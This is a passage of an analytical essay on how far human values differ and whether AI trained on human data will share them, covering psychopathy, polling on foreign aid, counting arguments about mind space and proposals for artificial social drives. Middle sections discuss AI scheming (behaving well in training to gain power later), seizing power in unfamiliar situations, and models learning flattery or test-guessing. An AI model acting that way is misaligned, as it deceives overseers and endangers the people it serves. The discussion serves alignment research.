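Even an accurate estimate of heritability would not show how deep a difference in values goes. Genes might make one person more fearful than another, and the fearful person might then believe that crime is rising and vote for longer sentences. The vote would be partly heritable, but accurate crime figures might still change it. Twin studies do make it unlikely that people's values differ only because they were brought up differently. That result is equally consistent with Dean's theory that people inherit different moral dispositions and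 with thousands of small genetic effects that selection never favoured.

### Intelligence and culture without concern for others

Psychopathy is the most extreme well-studied difference in concern for others. In the 1940s the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people who felt no remorse or shame and could not love, but seemed normal, charming and intelligent. He did not think all of them were criminals.

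Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopaths. With the standard checklist, which uses a long interview and official records, the figure was 1.2 per cent. Robert Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and it gives points for juvenile delinquency and varied crimes, so it may miss people who are callous but law-abiding. Estimates for particular groups have gone much higher, including one of 21 per cent cited in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*.

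Most of the evidence that Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, with psychopaths at the far end of ordinary variation in personality. If so, no single prevalence figure can be right, because each researcher has to choose a cutoff.

Psychopathy shows that neither intelligence nor a life spent in human culture guarantees ordinary concern for others. Psychopaths have a human brain, learn a human language and grow up among other people. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

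There are two reasons not to treat psychopaths as alien minds. First, some may have a capacity for empathy that they seldom use. Harma Meffert and colleagues reported in 2013 that when psychopathic offenders watched films of one hand hurting another, the brain areas that respond to one's own pain were less active than in other men. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Second, although psychopaths lack a motive that most people have, the things they want are usually familiar, such as money, status, sex or excitement.

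### Whether people have different values at all

Most disagreements about values are between people who do care about others, and it is less clear how deep these go. In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, complained that people discuss politics as if enough rational debate would reveal the solution best for everyone, when often there isn't one. If one policy is better for men and another is better for women, and people are largely selfish, the two sides will disagree even if they accept the same facts, and will have to bargain. Dai added that bargaining rewards self-deception, because people argue more persuasively for a policy that benefits them if they sincerely believe it benefits everybody.

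One commenter replied that nobody wants to be oppressed, hurt or killed, and that everybody wants friends, love and autonomy. The commenter argued that fundamental differences would matter only once people had secured all of these and their remaining disagreements were about things like architecture. Dai asked the commenter to imagine a world of two people, where Alice wants Alice to live and Bob wants Bob to live. Another participant called this a conflict of interest and said the term "value difference" should be kept for cases such as one person caring about sacredness and another about avoiding harm.

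The distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove Dai's problem. People who value money equally will still disagree about taxes if some of them can earn much more than others. The first commenter suggested that they would agree on what kind of society they wanted if they didn't know their position in it. Dai answered that people do know their position, and that this biases their guesses about what they would choose if they didn't.

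In his 2018 essay *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, Alexander argued that people are too quick to see their opponents as having alien values. He said he might have no value differences with the hijackers of 11 September 2001. If he had believed that their religion was literally true, that the West was destroying it and that a spectacular attack would start a successful uprising, he might have been willing to do what they did. He did not claim to know that they thought this way, only that the attack itself didn't prove otherwise.

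Alexander also doubted that people's stated principles reveal much about their values. In his view, people start with a jumble of impulses, notice some of them, call those a principle and dismiss the rest as noise. Two men may both care most about their wives and give a little to Africa, yet one may conclude that everyone matters equally and the other that we should put those closest to us first. Alexander pointed out that many American liberals and conservatives changed their views on immigration within about ten years, as their parties' positions changed. He thought they had felt both sympathy for immigrants and wariness of them all along.

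A reply, *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, goes further and suggests that most apparent differences in values are differences in factual beliefs. Before the United States struck Iran, one poll found only 23 per cent of Republicans in favour of an attack, while another, whose question included a condition about Iran's nuclear weapons, found only 27 per cent opposed. Many Republicans seem to have had no fixed preference about war, and their view depended on whether they thought Iran was building a bomb. But the essay also raises a problem for its own view. If people refuse to reconsider their beliefs because they would lose friends or peace of mind, their refusal is itself a kind of preference, and giving them more facts may not help.

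Alexander conceded that some value differences are real. He and a former girlfriend agreed on almost every political and social question, but she thought it was good to create additional happy people and he did not. They debated this about a dozen times and came no closer to agreement. He would also accept the extinction of half of all species in exchange for something useful, as long as they were obscure snails and sponges, which horrifies some environmentalists who share his politics. These cases are better evidence of differences in terminal values than most political disputes, because the people involved agreed about nearly everything else. Such differences have little effect on everyday politics, but they would matter enormously to someone with the power to decide how many people or species will exist.

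### Foreign aid

Foreign aid is a good test of these views, because pollsters have measured how people's opinions change when they learn a relevant fact. In February 2025, 58 per cent of the 1,322 American adults polled by KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, said the country was spending too much on aid. On average, respondents thought aid took up 26 per cent of the federal budget. When the pollsters told them the true figure was about 1 per cent, the share who said "too much" fell to 34 per cent.

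| Share who said "too much" | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 81% | 50% | −31 points |
| Independents | 65% | 39% | −26 points |
| Democrats | 29% | 15% | −14 points |

Learning this one fact reduced the gap between Republicans and Democrats from 52 points to 35, or by about a third. Some people may have changed their answer only because they inferred from the question that they should. But other factual disagreements could also explain part of the remaining gap, since someone who thinks dictators steal most aid will consider even 1 per cent too much.

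In another poll, of 2,022 voters, the pollsters also described what aid had achieved. Support then rose from 54 to 70 per cent overall and reached 58 per cent among Republicans, according to Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid*. The Rockefeller Foundation commissioned the poll, and support might have risen less if voters had also heard the case against aid.

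Other reasons for supporting aid are instrumental. In the KFF poll, 86 per cent of Democrats but only 49 per cent of Republicans thought spending on health in poor countries helped protect Americans from infectious diseases. Someone who supports aid only for this reason should stop if it turns out not to protect Americans.

The terminal question is how much a foreigner's life matters compared with a fellow citizen's. A Republican-leaning argument that a man named Tunnell gave in PBS's *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much* was that "Americans need to worry about Americans." To see how such a value combines with beliefs, suppose the government can spend $10 million on saving two lives at home or on clinics abroad. Optimists think the clinics would save 2,000 lives, while pessimists think that corruption would reduce this to 200. The table shows what three voters would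 choose if they cared only about the number of lives saved, weighted by nationality:

| Value of a foreign life, if a life at home counts as 1 | Choice if the clinics save 2,000 | Choice if they save 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abroad (2,000 against 2) | Abroad (200 against 2) |
| 1/200 | Abroad (10 against 2) | Home (1 against 2) |
| 0 | Home (0 against 2) | Home (0 against 2) |

Evidence about corruption could change the second voter's mind, but not the first's or the third's. If the second and third voters are both pessimists, they will vote the same way, and nobody could tell from their votes that their values differ.

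Real people don't behave quite like any of these voters. Even the second, who values a foreigner at one two-hundredth of a compatriot, would move much health spending abroad if the optimists were right. Alexander observed that hardly any self-described cosmopolitans want to spend most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, on clinics in Africa. Some people who say a country should help only its own citizens have donated to foreign countries after natural disasters. When the American government sent help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami, Alexander heard nobody say the money would be better spent at home. Both groups seem to care about foreigners somewhat, without having settled on how much.

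Polls support this. Half of Republicans told KFF that spending 1 per cent of the budget on foreign aid was too much. In the same month, 84 per cent of Republicans in the Program for Public Consultation's *Foreign Aid 2025* (2025) said that the country should spend at least that much. IGC (2026) notes that Americans propose spending far more on aid than the country actually does. Someone who thinks aid takes a quarter of the budget may suggest 5 per cent and consider it a drastic cut, so their answer reveals little about how much they value foreigners.

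So Alexander is right about much of the dispute over aid, but Dai's point applies too. An American who depends on Medicaid and a Kenyan who depends on an American-funded clinic may agree about what each programme costs and achieves, and both want to be treated when ill. They would still want the government to spend the money differently, and more evidence would not change that.

### Values that people refuse to trade

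Alexander pictures opinions on aid as a bell curve, with everyone on the same line. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that a single scale leaves out important differences between types of value. People will give up a favourite flavour of jelly bean for a small discount, but many would be insulted by an offer of money to break a religious law, such as the Muslim prohibition on pork. Economists can describe both the taste for a flavour and the refusal to eat pork as preferences of different strengths, but Miller thinks that types of value also differ in how people learn them, how they change with age and how often people pretend to hold them.

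He was writing mainly about different types of value within one person. The idea also applies to disagreement between people when one treats as taboo something the other would weigh against other considerations. Since 1984, Republican presidents have generally denied certain aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, and Democratic presidents have lifted the ban. A supporter of the ban who thinks abortion is murder may accept every estimate of how many women's lives these organisations' clinics would save and still refuse to fund them. Unlike the second voter in the table above, who would change their mind if enough lives were at stake, this person would not be swayed by any number the clinics could plausibly save.

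An experiment described in de Kleer's *Different Values, Different Consequences* suggests that the distinction affects how people treat one another. Participants read about fictional people who agreed or disagreed with one of their values, and said how happy they would be to have each person as a neighbour or house-sitter. Disagreement made participants much less welcoming when they saw the value as a matter of right and wrong. They were generally least likely to see self-focused values, such as achievement and excitement, this way.

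Clark Barrett and colleagues found something similar in their study of intentions in ten societies. In one story, a man hit a weaker person because he sincerely believed it was praiseworthy to toughen the person up. None of the societies accepted this as an excuse, and on average people judged it more harshly than hitting someone on purpose without such a belief.

Even so, people of Miller's different types can understand each other. Most people have both taboos and tastes, and differ in which things they treat as which. Jacoby (2014), in *Is There a Culture War?*, found enormous variety in how Americans ranked seven values, including freedom, equality, morality and patriotism. But Dias found that citizens with different values agreed on which values went with which policies. So an American who ranks equality last can usually still tell which policies appeal to someone who ranks it first.

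### Whether learning and discussion bring people together

If disagreements come mostly from ignorance, people should converge as they learn more. The polls on aid are one example. In experiments, Bullock (2007) found that information about a policy's content affected opinions much more than learning which party supported it. Bullock also argued that when people resist evidence against their political beliefs, the evidence is usually weak, ambiguous or easy to avoid.

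Longer discussions can have larger effects. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for a weekend. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talked in mixed groups and questioned experts from both sides. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided the parties most sharply, and they did so more than those in a control group that stayed at home.

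But discussion can also move people's views further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged separate discussions among liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives in Colorado Springs. After talking about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. So the effect of deliberation depends on who takes part and what they read. Participants in Texas who moved towards the centre may have learned something, or they may have wanted to get on with the people at their table.

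*The cognitive basis of social behavior* found that more reflective people had weaker antisocial motives, such as a willingness to pay to harm someone, but did not always have weaker prosocial ones. This mildly supports the hope that reflection makes people kinder, but the paper compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if a spiteful person spent longer thinking.

Professional philosophers have spent longer than almost anyone thinking about what matters, but they still disagree. In a large 2020 survey, roughly a third favoured each of the three main families of ethical theory, which are based on consequences, duties and virtues. Philosophers who disagree about theories may agree about most practical cases, and some writers imagine people reflecting for much longer than a career. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that intelligent people need only a few more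 years of thought to agree.

### Why nobody can yet measure values on reflection

Values on reflection are what someone would value after learning more and thinking longer. Researchers can't observe them, because nobody has finished learning and thinking. Researchers can only see how people's values shift after they learn one fact or spend a weekend in discussion, and then guess whether any change would continue, stop or reverse with more reflection.

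People's choices don't reveal their values either, since different combinations of values and beliefs can produce the same choice, as with the two pessimistic voters. An interviewer could ask people to imagine that no aid is stolen, but someone who has distrusted aid for years may not really accept that assumption.

There is also no agreed way to reflect. Suppose a woman could spend 500 years reading moral philosophy. If she read the utilitarians as a student and the Confucians in old age, she might reach a different view than if she had read them in the reverse order, and neither view would obviously be the correct account of her values. She would also need a rule for telling a good argument from effective manipulation, and her present values might influence her choice. More recently, Dai wrote that solving these problems seems to require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy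 that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. He added that people partly use moral views to compete for status but rarely admit it, since admitting it would lower their status. If the woman's friends admired her for her views, she might spend the 500 years defending them without testing them.

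## Whether human similarity implies that AI will be different

Evidence about people bears on AI only through a further argument, which Yudkowsky's map suggests but does not spell out. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. There are vastly many possible minds.
2. Human minds form a small cluster among them.
3. People make AI by a different process from the one that produced human minds.
4. Therefore, an AI will probably fall outside the human cluster.
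5. Therefore, it will probably not share human values.

The first premise is true on almost any definition of a mind. The genetic evidence supports the second, as long as "small" means small by comparison. The third is true of any AI that isn't a copy of a human brain. But together they don't establish the fourth step. English sentences are also a tiny cluster among the vast number of possible strings of letters, and a printing press works nothing like a human mouth, but it still prints English because people set the type.

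The fifth step needs its own support, because whether a mind falls inside the human cluster doesn't by itself show what it values. An AI might value honesty even if it falls outside the cluster because it has no body, reads much faster than people and runs as thousands of copies. A psychopath may care about nobody and still be inside the cluster.

### Two to the trillionth power

In the 2008 essay that contains the map, Yudkowsky quantified the first premise. He considered only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are about 2 to the trillionth power such designs, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. Any one of them could disprove a claim that all minds do something, or confirm a claim that at least one does. The blogger Gyges objects in *Counting Arguments and AI* that most things created at random would not be minds.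 But even a tiny fraction of that many designs would be an enormous number.

The large number of possible minds is a good reason to distrust claims about all of them. For example, a single highly intelligent but cruel mind would refute the view that any sufficiently intelligent being would realise that cruelty is wrong and stop being cruel, and it would be strange if so large a set did not contain one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Gyges, otherwise a harsh critic of Yudkowsky, accepts the thesis as roughly correct.

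A few universal claims are still true. For example, no design in the set can start with a record of two trillion random coin tosses in its memory, because its whole description is too short to hold them. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases by speaking of "almost any" logically consistent property.

We can't tell which minds are likely from the number of possible minds. We need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each mind or group of minds. For example, there are about a million strings of 20 binary digits. If a machine tosses a coin for each digit, it produces 20 zeros about once in a million tries. Now suppose it instead tosses coins to write a short program, then prints the program's output. If the instruction for printing 20 zeros takes only 5 bits, it comes up about once in 32 tries. The set of possible strings is the same, but 20 zeros are now more than 30,000 times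 as likely.

AIXI, a theoretical ideal reasoner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, weights its hypotheses by simplicity in this way. Yudkowsky mentioned it in his essay as something so alien that we might not recognise it as a mind. Gyges finds this ironic, because AIXI's mathematics puts most of the probability on a small, simple part of the space. But a preference for simplicity would not necessarily help us, because a goal such as making paperclips may take far fewer bits to describe than everything people care about.

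Predictions about AI should depend on how likely developers are to build each design, and developers don't choose each bit of a design at random. A commenter already asked Yudkowsky in 2008 whether beings with human origins could produce every possible AI.

### Other arguments that count possibilities

Gyges compares the inference to a creationist argument that evolution could not have found a working protein, because very few of the possible arrangements of a protein's building blocks do anything useful. Some creationists put the odds at one in 10¹⁵⁰. But evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling each one from scratch in a single attempt, and selection removes the changes that fail. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent alike, so a few changes can turn one into the other.

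On this view, Yudkowsky's institute makes the same mistake about AI. In his 2013 summary of its theses, Yudkowsky warned of a superintelligence with randomly generated goals. He and Soares wrote in 2025 that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges argues that this language makes sense only if they are comparing the sizes of two sets and imagining something like a random draw.

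This is convincing about the 2013 sentence and less so about the book. Someone can think, without counting anything, that the way training works makes it almost certain to miss human values, and Yudkowsky and Soares do offer reasons of that kind. The comparison with evolution is also less comforting than it sounds, because a search that isn't random can still reliably lead to bad results. Selection found working proteins because animals with broken ones tended to die, but it also produced parasites such as tapeworms.

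In 2024 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Pope made a related objection in the essay "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". Among other arguments, they criticized one that Carlsmith had examined in a report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. The argument is that far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for other reasons. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn.

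To see why, suppose a network learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 1,000 labelled images, and then has to label 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new images, or about 10³⁰, and a network could produce any of them while labelling the first 1,000 perfectly. Almost all of these labellings get about half the new images wrong. Real networks get nearly all the new images right, because training finds some patterns far more easily than others.

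Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A network can compute a simple pattern with many different settings but an erratic one with very few, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks learn. He thought such a count could still support the worry about scheming. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but said his own argument was looser. He argued that if many kinds of goal could lead to scheming, and nobody can say which goals training will produce, people should take the possibility seriously. He considered experiments the most promising source of evidence.

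In his reply, Hubinger keeps the method viable by dropping the idea that the size of a space matters in itself. A count of settings is informative because training starts from random settings and adjusts them, so the count is some evidence of what training will find. Carlsmith's version is harder to refute, but it only supports taking scheming seriously, not assigning it a high probability.

Success with handwritten digits also doesn't show that an AI's values will carry over to new situations. If every cow in the training photographs is standing on grass, a network may learn to detect grass. It will do well on new photographs of the same kind and fail on a cow at the beach. Replying to comments on his 2023 essay, Pope cited an experiment in which a language model relied on shortcuts like this after a little pretraining, but moved towards proper linguistic rules after more. That result is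 encouraging about grammar, but with values, the unfamiliar situation might be the AI's first real opportunity to seize power, which developers can't safely arrange as a test.

### Few ways to build a mind

The probabilities may depend on what developers can build. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* tries to describe what they can build, starting with the geometry of the sphere.

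Pope's warning about judging similarity by volume applies even to a solid ball. A ball half as wide as another has an eighth of its volume in three dimensions, but less than a trillionth in 40 dimensions. Human minds could therefore extend across half the width of mind space in every direction and still fill almost none of its volume.

Photographs illustrate Pope's point that real data don't fill the space around them. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 dots is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, one for the brightness of each dot. If a photographer takes pictures of the same vase, changing only the camera's angle, its height and the brightness of the lamp, three numbers identify each picture. The pictures all lie on a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, with an intrinsic dimension of three. Almost every other point in the space looks like static. Pope argues that the powerful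 minds people could build in the near future lie on a manifold that is tiny compared with mind space, and that humans are closer to it than the sphere suggests.

To support his claim that few learning processes work, he lists eleven alternatives that researchers have tried and says that most of them don't work very well. They include networks that edit their own settings, architectures designed by simulated evolution, and learning rules modelled on biological neurons. The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, does work, and it is also very general. Engineers developed it for language, then found that with hardly any changes it could also learn to recognise images, process sound and play games. Developers also have few sources with enough human writing, and much of what they use comes from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

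These are reasons to expect that the first powerful AIs will resemble one another. Whether they will resemble us depends on how long both reasons stay true. A method that nobody had tried by 2023 could still work, even though the listed ones had failed. Gyges, who agrees with Pope about most of this, accepts that some training, such as training on pure mathematics, has nothing human in it. An AI that learned only from such tasks would acquire few human values, if any.

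### Training 30 million settings with 40 numbers

Pope's most striking evidence for a small manifold is an image-recognition experiment by Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*. They first trained a network normally and recorded how its parameters, the settings that training adjusts, changed. From this record they calculated a small number of directions that accounted for most of the movement. They then trained the network again, letting the parameters move only in those directions. With 40 directions, it did about as well as networks with thousands or even millions of free parameters. The network in Pope's example had nearly 30 million parameters and learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

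Each of the 40 numbers shifts a vast number of the original parameters together, a little like a single slider that makes a whole photograph warmer. Pope concludes that this method would produce a manifold of possible "minds" with at most 40 dimensions, inside a space of 30 million dimensions. He accepts that ordinary training is much less restrictive, but still expects the intrinsic dimension of its results to be tiny.

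That expectation goes well beyond what the experiment showed. Li and colleagues found their directions by first training the full network, so they already knew where a good solution lay. Showing that a second training run can reach the same solution along those directions doesn't show how many other good solutions exist. A different starting point or different data might give a different set of 40 directions.

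Minds that vary along only a few dimensions can also still differ a lot. If a mind could take ten distinguishable positions along each of 40 dimensions, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible minds. And since the network only labelled photographs, we can't infer from the result whether values vary in few ways.

### If humans are fixed on 37 dimensions out of 40

The LessWrong commenter Vaniver replied that Pope was right about manifolds but had not really contradicted Yudkowsky. Vaniver argued that when Yudkowsky says humans are the same model of car in different colours, he is already claiming that human minds have a low intrinsic dimension. Taken literally, that dimension is three, since three numbers specify a colour. If minds vary in 40 dimensions and humans differ in only three of them, Yudkowsky's picture is basically correct. Vaniver agreed that a picture with 40 million dimensions, with humans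 differing in only three, would be comically wrong, but did not think Yudkowsky had meant that.

Some arithmetic supports Vaniver. Even after Pope reduces mind space from 30 million dimensions to 40, humans still occupy only a tiny part of it. If each dimension has only two positions, there are 2⁴⁰ possible minds, about a trillion, and humans occupy eight of them, or one in 137 billion.

Pope answered that data matter more than architecture, because a network's design and training algorithm contain little information compared with what the network learns. In his view, human data can therefore bring an AI surprisingly close to people. He admitted that huge gaps remain between what a language model learns from and what a human brain learns to do. But he thought an AI could get very close to humans in the ways that matter for values and behaviour, without having all the brain's quirks.

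The disagreement is now about which of the 37 features human data can determine. If training on human writing gives an AI the human version of 30 features and leaves the other seven to a coin flip each, the AI will match us on all 37 only one time in 128. If training determines 36, the AI will match us half the time. Nobody has counted such features, and some matter far more than others, as the example of psychopaths shows.

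A thought experiment from another online debate of the time separates the effects of what a mind learns from and how it is built. One participant, who thought AIs would be more alien than literal aliens, imagined raising alien children in an orphanage on Earth, where they watched television, played video games and read the internet. He expected them to end up closer to us than language models are. His opponent thought they would mostly grow up to be earthlings in alien bodies, provided their brains were about the size of ours and had evolved in a roughly similar way.

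To support this, the opponent pointed out that children from isolated tribes adopt the culture of the distant societies that raise them. But those children have human brains, so their example doesn't show how culture would affect a different kind of brain. Chimpanzees are a better test. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. She picked up some human habits but never learned to speak. Human surroundings shape a mind only as far as it is able to absorb them. Language models can absorb text much better than Gua could, but nobody has shown that they can absorb everything else a child gets from its upbringing.

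The opponent also conceded that two AIs could have exactly the same picture of the world and still want different things, and might try to kill each other. He thought AI could pick up values as well as facts from human writing, because it contains people's plans and judgements, but he didn't think this was guaranteed.

### What selection and training reward

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that the space of minds is large, but he groups humans with all other animals. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), he described all animal intelligence as a single point or a little cloud within that space. He argued that the pressure that shapes a mind matters most, more than whether the mind runs on neurons or chips.

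Natural selection shaped animals in a dangerous physical world, where failing at any important task could kill them. In his view, this gave them drives for self-preservation, status, dominance and reproduction, along with fear, anger and disgust. Because many animals live in groups, it also gave them many abilities for understanding others, forming alliances and telling friends from enemies.

Three other pressures shape language models. Most of their training rewards them for imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving set problems, which encourages them to guess what a task is testing. Companies also compare versions of a product and keep the ones that bring users back, which favours flattery. Karpathy calls this commercial evolution. He considers language models humanity's first contact with a non-animal intelligence, but thinks the contact is muddled because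 the models learn from things humans have made.

Karpathy's account is a sketch without measurements, but it describes what developers select for, which a count of minds can't do. It also qualifies Pope's account, which gave reinforcement learning only a small part in modern training, because Karpathy wrote that developers were using it more and more. Rewards for solving problems carry less information about human life than human writing does, so the case for similarity weakens as these rewards make up more of the training.

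The list also shows why a different mind need not be more dangerous. If Karpathy is right that the drive for dominance comes from natural selection, an AI trained only to imitate text and answer questions would lack one of the main sources of that drive in people. It might still copy the drive from human writing, or seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Either possibility would need a separate argument, because Karpathy's comparison gives a reason to expect different motives but doesn't establish which mind would be more dangerous.

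### Familiar and strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence familiar if it thinks like us and strange if it doesn't. They note that this depends on who "we" are. To someone in a WEIRD society, a hunter-gatherer's intelligence is less familiar than a neighbour's, and an octopus's is less familiar than a dog's.

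An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, by acting like us, or inwardly, by working the same way. A Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, checks only outward familiarity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few humans would make, since its inner workings are so different from ours.

Their main example comes from programs that recognise images. Researchers can make such a program confidently misidentify what is in a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who had concluded that the programs understand nothing. A program and a person can therefore agree about thousands of ordinary photographs for different reasons,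 and nobody will notice until they disagree about an unusual one.

This is a problem for anyone who infers from an AI's humanlike answers that it has a humanlike mind. Training on human data rewards outward familiarity, meaning agreement with people on the cases in the data, but doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are writing about ability. It would take a further argument to show that an AI's values would fail in the same way, so that it showed ordinary kindness in most situations and did something bizarre in a few.

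They also call AI the strangest intelligence we have yet encountered, because even an octopus has a body and looks for food and mates. This fits awkwardly with the rest of their paper, where they argue that intelligence has so many dimensions that nobody can rank minds on a single scale without making arbitrary choices. The same should be true of strangeness. An octopus is more like us in having a body and needing to eat, while a language model is more like us in being able to explain a will or translate a love letter, so which one is stranger depends on how much weight we give each similarity.

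Yudkowsky's essay has a similar weakness. He wrote that a person may have more in common with a petunia than one AI has with another, because people and petunias both rely on ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. A commenter objected that *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu both contain the word "the", yet *Hamlet* has much more in common with a Russian novel. Shared parts are weak evidence of similarity unless they are the parts we care about. A human and an AI might both keep promises despite having no parts in common, and having the same genes doesn't guarantee that two humans will.

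### What the width of human mind space changes

The similarity of human minds does not by itself show whether AI will be different, because that depends far more on how people make the AI than on how much humans vary. If human minds were a million times more varied, they would still be a tiny fraction of 2 to the trillionth power possible designs, and a design drawn at random would still fall outside the human range. Even if all humans had identical minds, a laboratory that perfectly copied one person's brain would produce an AI with a human mind.

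Anyone who expects AI to have different values needs another premise, that the training methods developers are likely to use won't fix the features that govern how an AI treats people, or will push those features away from ours. In the same discussion with Pope, Vaniver suggested a version of this premise, that an aligned AI is a narrow target and most combinations of training data and scoring rule would miss it. This argument again relies on counting, this time of training methods instead of minds, and developers don't choose their methods at random either. It would be a strong argument if someone showed that the methods that attract developers, because they are cheap or produce a capable system, also miss the target.

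Anyone who expects AI to share our values has to assume that training on human data gives it those values, and that they persist through later training and in situations the data never covered. Pope's evidence that few learning processes work doesn't establish this, because those few could all produce minds that are clever, fluent and indifferent to us.

Pope thinks that human minds are spread widely through the region that engineers can reach, which makes it more likely that an AI's mind will be close to some person's. But the more people vary, the less we learn from knowing that an AI is humanlike, and the less comfort we can take from the similarity. The person it most resembles might be someone who would share money equally with a stranger or someone who would keep it all.

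## What makes people share values, and whether AI training supplies it

An AI could turn out like the person who shares the money or the one who keeps it, depending partly on why people share. Writers on alignment mostly attribute sharing to inborn social drives, a common culture, or a life spent among rough equals who punish bad conduct. AI training could supply one of these without the others. Differences between people help show how much each contributes.

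### Using your own brain to understand other people

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that empathy began as a by-product of predicting other people. On their account, our ancestors needed to predict who would help them and who would betray them. Other people's brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain and could evolve to use it to simulate someone else, by taking on that person's knowledge and preferences and seeing what thoughts followed. The simulation was never fully separate from the simulator's own feelings, so imagining another person's pain hurts a little. This is why you may wince when you see someone drop a rock on their toe.

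Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can't use the same shortcut, because an AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes or pain signals, and it can't predict what people will find funny by checking what it finds funny itself. It has to learn to model people from scratch, as something unlike itself. They admit that their story is oversimplified. More broadly, they argue that kindness arose because our ancestors became social before they were clever enough to work out the benefits of alliances by explicit reasoning. An alien species that became good at arithmetic before it became social might care about relatives in exact proportion to their shared ancestry, and about nobody else.

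Differences among people suggest that this account is incomplete. Psychopaths have human brains, and many understand other people well enough to manipulate them, but they feel little concern for them. Ordinary people can vividly imagine an enemy's pain and enjoy it. So a similar brain isn't enough to produce kindness, and something else must determine whether another person's imagined pain feels bad, good or neutral. If developers could find out what that is, they might be able to attach it to an AI's model of people, even though the AI learned that model differently.

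Language models also partly reverse the human order, in which a person starts with a self and uses it to model others. A network first learns to model a huge number of human writers in pretraining, and post-training then draws on those models to give it a character of its own. According to one theory, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters the network learned to imitate. If so, an assistant that comforts a grieving user relies on much of what it learned about how kind people write.

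*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts this theory for the sake of argument but doubts that it will make artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe. The training data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that reinforcement learning made superintelligent would have to extrapolate how its character would behave. Its extrapolation might be very different from what people would conclude by reflecting on their own values. The objection is strongest for situations no human has faced, such as having the power to redesign everyone's brain, because human writing contains fiction and speculation about them but no record of what a kind person did.

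### What an artificial social drive would need

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at Astera, has spent years studying why people care about one another's feelings. In 2026 he described how developers might build something similar into a future AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, as he believes the brain does, rather than into today's language models. In his account, innate drives supply the rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Two of these rewards are social. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when another person seems happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when another person thinks well of you. A similar mechanism can make an apparent enemy's suffering pleasant, and Byrnes would try to leave that mechanism out of an AI.

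He thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. In people, the desire for approval counteracts this danger because it grows into pride in being honest, following norms and respecting what others want. That pride doesn't need a real audience. Some people ask themselves what Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would think of them, and they can't get a better answer by brainwashing that figure.

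To build such drives, developers would first have to give the AI concepts of human emotions and label them so that its reward system could detect them. This is difficult because a learning system stores what it learns in patterns that nobody has labelled in advance. The AI would then have to apply the concepts to the right beings. Otherwise, it might care about people as little as most people care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Finally, noticing an emotion would have to trigger a reward of the right strength. Byrnes has no complete model of human emotions and doesn't know how to balance sympathy against approval.

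Even if an AI had a working desire for approval, Byrnes expects it would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because other people's reactions depend directly on how it comes across. He would therefore start by giving the AI a dislike of being confused. Someone who loves understanding things may come to admire people who explain them truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same, as he thinks happened to him. The result would be a truth-seeking, disagreeable, nerdy AI that told people what it had worked out about the dangers of superintelligence. Although he calls this his favourite plan, he expects it to fail.

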